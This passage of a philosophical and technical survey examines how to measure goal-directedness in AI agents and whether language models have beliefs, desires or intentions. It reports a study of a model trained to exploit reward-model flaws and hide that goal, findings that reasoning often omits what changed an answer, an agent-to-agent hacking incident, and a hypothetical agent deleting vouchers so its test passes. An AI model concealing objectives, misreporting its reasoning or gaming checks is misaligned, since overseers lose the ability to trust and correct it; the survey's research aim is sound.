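A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, and one that always runs away scores 0.69. This follows from the first property, because multiplying the utility function by −1 turns seeking cheese into avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by saying they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's record with cheese is an accident. Anyone who dislikes it, they add, can put a minus sign in front of the score when an agent does worse than chance. Adding the sign seems wise if the purpose is to decide whether a program is safe to release.

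The triviality problem returns if a goal may refer to the agent's own actions. As with the weathercock, any agent that never acts at random then gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does. With MEG, the observer chooses which facts the goal may concern, and can avoid this problem by leaving out the agent's actions. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, as it would by tossing a coin, so it scores 0 with respect to cheese, though it would score 0.69 with respect to its own movements. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces.

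Leaving out actions doesn't fully remove the problem. If the observer asks which end of the corridor the mouse is at afterward, the mouse that always goes left again scores 0.69, since its final position shows which way it went. The mouse may in fact like the left end, but the observer had to choose to consider that goal, and a low score for cheese might only mean that she tested for the wrong one.

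The score also depends on the situations in which an observer watches the agent. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the end, so the assumption that the agent wants the coin and the assumption that it wants to reach the end predict its moves equally well. The observer can tell these goals apart only in a level where the coin is somewhere else.

### Ability and effort

A mouse may miss the cheese because it has a poor sense of smell. Suppose one mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 80 percent of the time, while another could always find the cheese and bothers to only 80 percent of the time. An observer who records only where the cheese is and where the mice go will give both a MEG of 0.19. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate such cases by comparing an agent's results with what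 its abilities allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

If the result is the share of trials in which the mouse gets the cheese, random movement gives 0.5. The mouse with the bad nose scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1, and the careless one scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

| Mouse | MEG | Relative to ability |
|---|---|---|
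| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 1 |
| Does its best with a nose that is right 80% of the time | 0.19 | 1 |
| Could always find the cheese but goes to it 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |
| Could always find the cheese but always runs away | 0.69 | −1 |

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues applied their formula to eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The models typed commands to act in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimeters high. They could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10 percent.

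One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. In another, the researchers gave the models the blocks' heights and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. In a third, the models also had to build the towers, with a 20 percent chance that an action would be replaced by a random one and a 20 percent chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The last task combined all of these steps, and the models had to measure the blocks themselves. To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers tested the steps separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a model that fully used those abilities.

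Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They still seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a worse tower than it could have because it didn't.

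The scores reflected how fully a model used its abilities, not just how well it performed. No model did the third task perfectly, but the two leaders came close to using all the ability they had. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

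A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is lazy. The formula measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and a model with a low score could still be strongly pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues point out that training may have rewarded the models for short answers, so a model that measures each block once might be doing very well at finishing quickly. Losing track in a long conversation was not the full explanation for the Gemini models, which generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when left to do the whole task alone. The models are also old by now, and these results are no reason to assume that their successors would get similar scores.

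### Looking for a goal inside the network

A mouse that runs away from cheese in a corridor may dislike cheese, or it may love cheese and have its sense of direction reversed. Both explanations fit everything it does there, so researchers have tried to find out what is going on inside trained agents.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, a "mouse" whose cheese had always been near the top right corner during training. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for always guessing "cheese".

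About halfway through the network, its activity at each moment consists of 32,768 numbers in 128 grids. In 11 of these grids, the high values were at the cheese's location. When the researchers raised a single number in one of the 11, the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the real cheese was more effective at redirecting the mouse, so the network probably also tracked the cheese in other ways.

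This is about as close to a dial as one could hope to find in such a network. Mini and colleagues call it a representation of the goal, but they could equally be said to have given the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was. In that case, whatever made the mouse go to cheese lay elsewhere in the network.

Plans are easier to recognize. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of how the boxes move. Small classifiers called probes, trained on the network's internal activity, could predict for each square whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Together these predictions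 usually formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes became more accurate if the agent had to wait before its first move.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity. On boards with a short route and a long one, they added the pattern for "never" along the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. The agent then took the long route in 56 to 99 percent of cases, depending on which layer they changed and whether the route was for the agent or a box. Random patterns of similar strength had this effect in only 4 to 34 percent of cases. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) has since explained much of how such a network builds its plans.

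Unlike a torpedo, this agent has an internal record of later steps that guides the earlier ones. That is part of what Bratman means by an intention, but the experiments don't test whether the agent has settled on its plan, as the planner in his example settled on learning Portuguese.

The evidence of goal-directedness is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI language model that Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave the model a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. But when they added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suspect that the model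 had learned from its training that keys usually matter in games, and didn't always suppress this association.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70 to 75 percent of the squares correctly. It tended to blur the positions of the agent and the goal, but its best guesses were within two squares on average. The model's moves were optimal on these reconstructed maps 82.5 percent of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the reconstructed one, which is consistent with the model heading for the goal using an imprecise internal map.

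This is a promising way to tell whether an agent has a bad map or isn't pursuing the goal, but the results need careful interpretation. The real grid fits about 87 percent of the model's moves, slightly more than the reconstructed grids do. Two of the four directions often bring an agent closer to its goal, so even an unrelated map would match some mistakes by chance. When the researchers changed the activity in a single layer at the places where their probes had read it, the model's behavior stayed the same. It changed only when they altered all the layers together, and only at certain other points in the text. The probes may therefore have read a copy of the map that the model doesn't use to choose its moves.

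### Are the goals only in the observer's description?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen for it.

Rajcic and Søgaard replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. Random movement is a perfect strategy for reaching the black hole, so we can't distinguish a mouse that wants to reach it from one wandering about. They think that whether this mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we set up the model. But as long as both directions lead to the same result, MEG is 0 for every mouse, because assuming that the mouse wants the black hole doesn't help us predict which way it will turn. This result gives MEG an advantage over frameworks that count a stone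 as perfectly rational if nothing it does can help.

They make a similar complaint about a maze with no cheese in it. They accept that a mouse scores 0 there, but object that 0 is also the highest possible score, so all mice are equally goal-directed toward the missing cheese. This is true but not a problem for the measure, because, as MacDermott and colleagues say, a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A mouse that wanted to reach a black hole would also score 0, and we could only detect that goal by giving the mouse a black hole it could avoid.

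The objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to get hold of it. Adding a condition to a goal always gives a slightly different goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which of these goals the mouse has. Scheffler's example of a cat waiting for a mouse, or perhaps for cream, raised the same difficulty.

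Experiments can settle some of these questions. Before Langosco and colleagues offered their agent a yellow gem and a red line, it was unclear whether the agent was after yellow things or diagonal lines. Afterward, "yellow things" was clearly the better description. But an experiment can only compare goals that somebody has thought of, and there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested. For some of these there may be no fact to find, just as there may be none about whether "glug" meant only methane. A measure therefore can't identify an agent's one true goal, but it can show that the CoinRun agent isn't after coins.

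Some recent results also suggest that observers discover more than Rajcic and Søgaard allow. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular color and shape in mazes. Some had one goal throughout, and others switched to a second goal halfway. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects, including unfamiliar colors and shapes. Nothing in training had pushed the agent to choose consistently between these objects. Even so, when the researchers gave each object a single score, like a chess rating, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of the pairs that had not been used to calculate them.

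Agents that had switched goals still tended to favor features of the old one. These agents usually relied more on shape than color, whereas the mouse with the yellow gem had favored color. The researchers chose which objects to test, but they couldn't have made the agents' choices fit a consistent ranking just by describing those choices differently.

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) broadens the objection with the concern that if observers are free to pick the variables that make up a system until a goal appears, the goal depends much more on the observer than on the world. According to *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), every attribution of agency depends on arbitrary choices of this kind, which together make up a reference frame. The mouse that always goes left, for example, scores 0 if the assumed goal is cheese and 0.69 if it is the left end of the corridor.

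A goal-directedness score is relative to the goal an observer chooses to test, much as a car's speed is relative to a frame of reference. The score is still objective, because any two observers who test that mouse for cheese will get 0. However, physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, while nobody can work out the mouse's score for cheese from its score for the left end. Some choices of goal are also more useful than others for predicting what an agent will do next.

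Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, since many different sets of weights can do the same job. This gives good reason to expect that a probe made for one network won't work on another, but not to dismiss the maze and Sokoban experiments, which looked at a single network's activity while it was working and changed its behavior by editing that activity.

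The measures work worst when agents respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese, each able to watch the other. If one turns away from the scent, it may be bluffing, or it may just have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse's best response depends on which is true and on what the first mouse expects it to do. To predict what a cheese-loving mouse would do, an observer has to model each mouse's reasoning about the other, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. MEG treats everything around an agent as a fixed environment, so it would give a misleading score or none at all. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest watching many agents interact in realistic simulations instead. They think the existing measures can still be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions.

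AI agents already influence one another's goals outside simulations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. They got the goal from another AI agent, not from a person. Testing one of those agents alone beforehand might have shown how persistently it pursued the goals it was given, but not which goal it would later adopt.

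## Language models: as-if beliefs, real ones, or a played character

Suppose a bakery asks an AI agent to move its online shop to a new payment company without losing any orders. The agent writes a ten-step plan and copies the order records. It then finds that the new company's software rejects the old gift vouchers, so it writes a converter for them and tests it. The job takes nine hours, and the owner checks on it twice. If a person had done this, nobody would doubt that she intended to get the shop working.

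The agent has two parts. One is a language model, a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The other is an ordinary program that picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This program also carries out any commands the model writes. Developers first train the network to predict existing text, then to produce responses that people or other AI systems rate highly.

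AI companies avoid the question of intention when they define their products. OpenAI, for example, calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" (Lassiter and Bent, *Defining AI Agents*, 2026), a definition that doesn't require them to want anything. But an agent's plan does much of what Bratman says an intention does. The agent adopts it early, then works out the details and means as it goes. Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that coding agents often write a list of steps and then follow it.

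### What would the goal belong to?

The same trained network serves many people at once. If two chess opponents both ask it for help, it will help each of them beat the other. So although the network is the obvious thing to credit with the goal, it can hardly want both players to win. At most it wants something more general, such as to help whoever is asking.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the thing we talk to is tied to a single conversation. Congdon (2025) sets out Chalmers's reasoning in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. We can't be talking to the network's weights, because they are only numbers and do nothing until a computer runs them. We can't be talking to a particular computer either, because it handles many conversations and can pass any of them to another machine halfway through. That leaves the thread, a series of processing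 steps that each receive the record of the conversation so far. On this view, the bakery's agent is the thread that carries the plan and the news about the vouchers.

Congdon doubts that threads are so unified. Somebody could in principle switch to a different model after every word, and the text would probably still make sense. Or a user could tell the model to act as a Python interpreter from then on and output only code. The record would continue, but whatever the user had been talking to would seem to be gone.

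Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, compares a chatbot to an actor playing a part. One of his examples is Twenty Questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has settled on an object. A simple chatbot that writes the same words may not have settled on anything, and if the user reruns the game from the same point, it may reveal a different object that fits all its earlier answers. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes the model as a simulator that maintains a set of possible characters. By Bratman's standard, a player who hasn't settled on an object doesn't intend to reveal any particular one. The bakery's agent is different because its plan is in the text that every later step takes as input.

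Shanahan does not think role play rules out belief forever. He wrote in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that we can gradually be less cautious about the word "belief" as a system gains senses and ways to act. A simple chatbot can't find out whether a pot is full of water, but the bakery's agent can try a voucher, see that it fails, and change course. He also thought that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory might narrow the gap between playing a character with desires and a self and actually having them.

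The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls the lasting companion in a chat an illusion. Data centers in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas may process successive steps of the same conversation, with only a written record to connect them. He compares this to a doctor who takes over a patient with only the previous doctor's notes to go on.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that two running copies of one model are more like a doctor and her exact duplicate, with the same memories and dispositions, than like two doctors. They admit that this comparison doesn't cover chats that switch between different models. Their main answer is that the character exists in the conversation, where the user and the model each keep predicting what the other will do, and that Birch looks for it in the wrong place.

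Keeling and Street test this idea on a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard called Cadenza. Knowing the Queen's temper helps an onlooker predict the game. But the onlooker doesn't need to treat the characters as having minds of their own, because Roberta's and Callum's minds explain everything the characters do, and more reliably. In a chat with a language model, Keeling and Street think, no other mind behind the character offers a simpler explanation, so the character's own beliefs and desires are real patterns in Dennett's sense. They present this as plausible, not proven. It depends on the network having no goal that explains the character's behavior better, as Roberta's wish to have fun explains the Queen's.

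For the bakery's job, the written record seems to matter most. If the conversation grows too long and a new one starts with only the plan and some notes, the new one will probably keep converting vouchers. Companies also keep goals this way when their staff changes. A tendency that appears in thousands of unrelated conversations, such as concern for animals, is easier to attribute to the network.

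### From useful description to full-blown minds

Dennett's intentional stance is most useful here. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* contrasts language models with a hammer, since attributing beliefs to a hammer teaches us nothing about it. Most software is like the hammer, because programmers wrote down what it should do. But the bakery's agent was given no instructions about vouchers, and no engineer could work out from the network's weights what it should do about them. The owner can still predict that the agent will deal with the vouchers somehow, because it is trying to keep every order.

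A reader raised a good objection in a comment on that essay. People say that both a thermostat and a colleague "want" something, but they expect long-term planning only from the colleague. Nobody yet knows which expectations suit a language model. Even if the owner is right that the agent wants to keep the orders, she may be wrong to infer that it will tell her if it loses some.

Chalmers introduces terms for discussing such predictions without first settling what a belief is. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behavior, under an appropriate scheme, as showing that belief. Quasi-desires work the same way. A follower of Dennett would call these beliefs and desires, but Chalmers leaves open whether they are, so even Searle could agree that the agent quasi-believes the vouchers are incompatible. The definition depends heavily on the word "appropriate", which has to exclude attributions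 like the weathercock's belief that one wrong turn would ruin its chances forever.

A system needs very little to have quasi-beliefs, as Chalmers himself says. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover it. Congdon objects that a term this broad misses what makes language models interesting. He adds that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse at once if someone tells it to play a villain, which makes them look more like predictions of what a character would say than like a state of mind. That is a fair worry about a model's opinions in general, but it matters less in the bakery example if events during the job, such as error messages and an impatient owner, don't cause the same reversal. We can test that without deciding whether the quasi-desires are real.

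Philosophers who follow Fodor or Dretske say that a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in causing what the system does, so interpretable behavior alone is not enough. Goldstein and Levinstein examine five conditions that such philosophers have proposed and conclude that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that an internal state should carry information about the world, affect behavior, support sensible reasoning, have a structure that matches what it represents, and result from some process of selection.

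One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data didn't include the rules or any picture of the board. Probes trained on the model's internal activity could still identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. The model did equally well on games that began with an opening move left out of its training, so it wasn't just repeating memorized games.

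Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have desires than that they represent things such as a game board, although they find it hard to dismiss the evidence from the long jobs that coding agents now complete. They note that the user sets the agent's goal, and that a new session typically starts without memories of earlier ones, though some products now keep them. They add that training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests may leave the agent with a patchwork of tendencies rather than one set of desires.

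The first of these seems the weakest, because an employee who moves a website at her boss's request can fully intend to move it. The patchwork is a more serious problem, because the agent may lack what Okasha calls unity of purpose. Suppose the owner asks whether the agent has finished, and it hasn't. If one of its tendencies favors finishing and another favors pleasing the owner, we may not be able to say what the agent wants.

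Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the greatest threat to the claim that language models have goals. If small changes in wording lead a model to pursue different things, it is hard to see a single goal behind its behavior. They suggest that each session may create a separate agent, so that one wants to beat you at chess while another wants to write a poem. Or the model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say whatever serves it. These replies differ on whether the goal belongs to the agent in a session or to the model, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

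Someone who follows Searle would say that the agent's symbols, like Deep Blue's, have only derived meaning, and that its desire to finish is merely as-if. Hattiangadi and Schoubye go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), arguing that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain kinds of intentions, which language models can't plausibly have. If so, the agent's report that twelve vouchers failed means nothing. The owner can still learn from it that twelve failed, just as she can learn from smoke that the oven is on fire. But unlike smoke, the report can be mistaken, which is hard to square with the view that it means nothing.

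At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that language models are "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agents". They start from the observation that ChatGPT understands and answers questions. They then argue that mental states come in networks. Someone who answers a question correctly usually knows the answer, someone who acts usually has intentions, and someone who has intentions has goals. They conclude that we should take ChatGPT to have knowledge, intentions and goals unless we have a good reason not to.

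They treat answering questions as evidence of a mind, not as what having a mind consists in. If we see Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, and the possibility that he is innocent doesn't make us less sure. Searle's man in the room with the rule book shows only that something could behave like a speaker without understanding, and they think this possibility is no more worrying than the possibility that Jones is innocent.

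The evidence would be much weaker, though, if Jones were a pathologist, because we would expect to find him there even if he were innocent. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so we would expect them to sound like people with beliefs and desires whether or not they have any. Cappelen and Dever also rely on people being excellent detectors of minds, but Heider and Simmel's students readily saw minds in moving shapes. Success on a nine-hour job is better evidence than fluent conversation, because copying how people talk about vouchers would not be enough to make the converter work.

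Cappelen and Dever have a better reply to the charge that a model's intentionality is only derived. They imagine Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colors. She can think this only because she has learned words that physicists had already given a meaning, yet nobody denies that the belief is really hers. They add, much as Dennett did, that even her perceptions owe their content to evolution. If borrowed meaning doesn't prevent Alex from having beliefs, it shouldn't prevent a model either. Searle can still reply, as he could to Dennett's survival robot, that what matters is consciousness, which Alex has.

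### Do models say what they are after?

When Cappelen and Dever asked the model Claude what it wants, it listed five wants, including the wants to understand and to correct its mistakes. Two experiments from 2025 give reasons to treat such answers as weak evidence of what a model wants.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. The rates may well be different for newer models, but the result shows that a model can write a coherent explanation of its choice that leaves out what changed its answer.

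In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model whose goal they knew. They trained it on documents about 52 invented flaws in the programs that score AI responses, such as a weakness for recipes containing chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, though it was never rewarded for doing so. This suggests that it had a general goal of getting high scores and not just 47 separate habits, much as a heating controller that estimates temperatures can do things that no list of rules covers.

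The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this goal. They then asked four teams, who knew nothing about the training, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, using the training data or the network's internal activity. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

One method worked because a language model can write both sides of a conversation. The lines it wrote for the assistant did not reveal the goal, but the lines it wrote for the user did. So the information was in the network, and only the assistant character concealed it. Keeling and Street's account fits this model badly, since a goal in the network explains the assistant's behavior better than the goals the assistant professes. Goldstein and Levinstein's second reply, in which a stable wish to please lies behind varied outputs, fits better. But the researchers put the goal there on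 purpose, so the experiment shows that a model can be like this, not that ordinary models are.

### A test of intent for machines

Even people who disagree about whether an agent has intentions may need to decide how closely to supervise it. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test that uses behavior alone and makes no claim about consciousness. An evaluator gives the system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

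- Purpose: does it keep to a stable goal when something distracts it?
- Foresight: does it anticipate the consequences of its actions?
- Volition: does it start subtasks that nobody asked for?
- Temporal commitment: does it stick to a plan through delays and interruptions?
- Coherence: do its steps fit its goal, and its explanations fit its steps?

The score is the average of the five ratings. A system that scores below 1 is at level 0. Level 1 starts at 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. Suppose the bakery's agent gets 3 for everything except foresight, where it gets 2 because it sees only the immediate results of its actions. Its score is 14/5, or 2.8, which puts it at level 2. A version that also anticipated delayed effects would score 3.0 and reach level 3.

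Chiappetta and Mahari want supervision to increase with a system's level. Their example is an imaginary program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, revises clauses without being told to and scores about 3.0. They recommend that the lawyer approve the key clauses and that the program carry less over from one draft to the next. Designers decide how much memory, planning and tool access a system has, so they can also deliberately lower its score. Systems should not reach the highest levels by default.

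The reason for all this is a gap in the law. When an agent causes harm through a long chain of steps that nobody chose, the developer may not have had the state of mind that the law requires, and the user may have been too far from the decision. In that case no one is legally responsible, because the agent isn't a legal person and can't be liable.

Chiappetta and Mahari say they drew the five dimensions from American case law and from philosophy. Their references include Bratman, a treatise on torts and the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal statutes, but no court decisions. They also say that nobody has validated the test. Evaluators might disagree about the scores, and a system might behave differently when tested.

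A deeper difficulty is that the test measures a general capacity, whereas courts usually ask about a particular result. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's definition, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe the act might produce it, and act because of that belief. Suppose the bakery's agent deletes 300 vouchers that it can't convert, so that its final test will pass. A court couldn't tell from a score of 2.8 whether the agent intended to delete them.

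*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention for single results. Roughly, an agent intends a result if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that result been certain anyway. If the test had been certain to pass, the agent would have left the vouchers alone, so it intended the test to pass. It also intended the deletion, as its means. But it would have deleted the vouchers even if the customers had been certain to be angry about something else, so their anger was only a side effect. Lawyers call an almost certain side effect indirectly intended, which is enough for some legal purposes. To apply the definition, we need to know what the agent would have done in other circumstances, and if the agent is a program, we can often find out by running it again in those circumstances.

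Courts have so far decided cases without asking what a program intended. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that acting like an agent doesn't make software a legal agent. Some scholars still want the law to ascribe intentions to programs. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes how the European Union's AI Act treats a foreseeable result as one that the developer intended, which assigns the intention to a person or company that a court can punish.

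Chiappetta and Mahari's test seems more useful as a measure of risk than as a test of intent. A system that persists, plans ahead and starts its own subtasks can do a lot of damage before anyone notices, so there is good reason to watch it closely whether or not we call these traits intent.

### Could desires alone give an AI interests?

If having goals is enough for moral standing, it is hard to explain why a tree should count and a torpedo shouldn't. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini start from beliefs and desires, which require more than having a goal. They discuss language agents, programs that store their observations, goals and plans as sentences and use a language model to choose what to do next. They conclude that such agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. Fodor, for instance, thought that thinking takes place in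 an inner language, and these agents meet that requirement unusually literally because their inner language is English.

The next step relies on a well-known theory of well-being, which says that someone's life goes better the more their desires are satisfied. The theory doesn't require anyone to feel satisfied. If a father wants his daughter to be safe abroad, and she is, his desire is satisfied even if he never hears from her. If the bakery's agent really wants the shop to work, the theory implies that the agent is better off when it does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the chance that AI systems have well-being is high enough to take seriously, even for systems that are not conscious, though they don't claim to have proved that any do.

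Those who think consciousness is necessary can answer that the father is a misleading example, because he is conscious and would be miserable if he learned that his daughter was in danger. It is much less clear that her safety would be good for something that wants her to be safe but never experiences anything. Goldstein and Levinstein also allow that something may need consciousness as well as desires to be open to harm.

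Cappelen and Dever consider a similar objection, that a model isn't distressed or harmed when it fails to answer a question well. They reply that its desires are no less real because they came from training. That may be true, but a real desire can be frustrated without causing distress. They also list ways to make ChatGPT's "life" go less well, such as deleting it, training it on misinformation or asking it deliberately vague questions. Most people would find it hard to believe that a vague question harms a chatbot even slightly.

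*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a position in between. It argues that everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these in an undemanding way, but that consciousness calls for much more caution. This is sensible, but it makes the argument from desires harder to complete. A robot vacuum cleaner may also have desires in this undemanding sense, and few people think it matters morally whether it finishes cleaning the apartment. Everyday evidence may not show that a language model has the richer kind of desire that would matter morally.

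Anyone who accepts the argument also has to decide whose desires they are. Suppose the owner stops the agent after six hours and gives its notes to a new session, which finishes the job. If the desire belonged to the network, the network got what it wanted. If it belonged to the first conversation, whether it was satisfied depends on whether that agent wanted the shop to work or wanted to be the one who made it work, and the agent would have behaved the same way during those six hours in either case.
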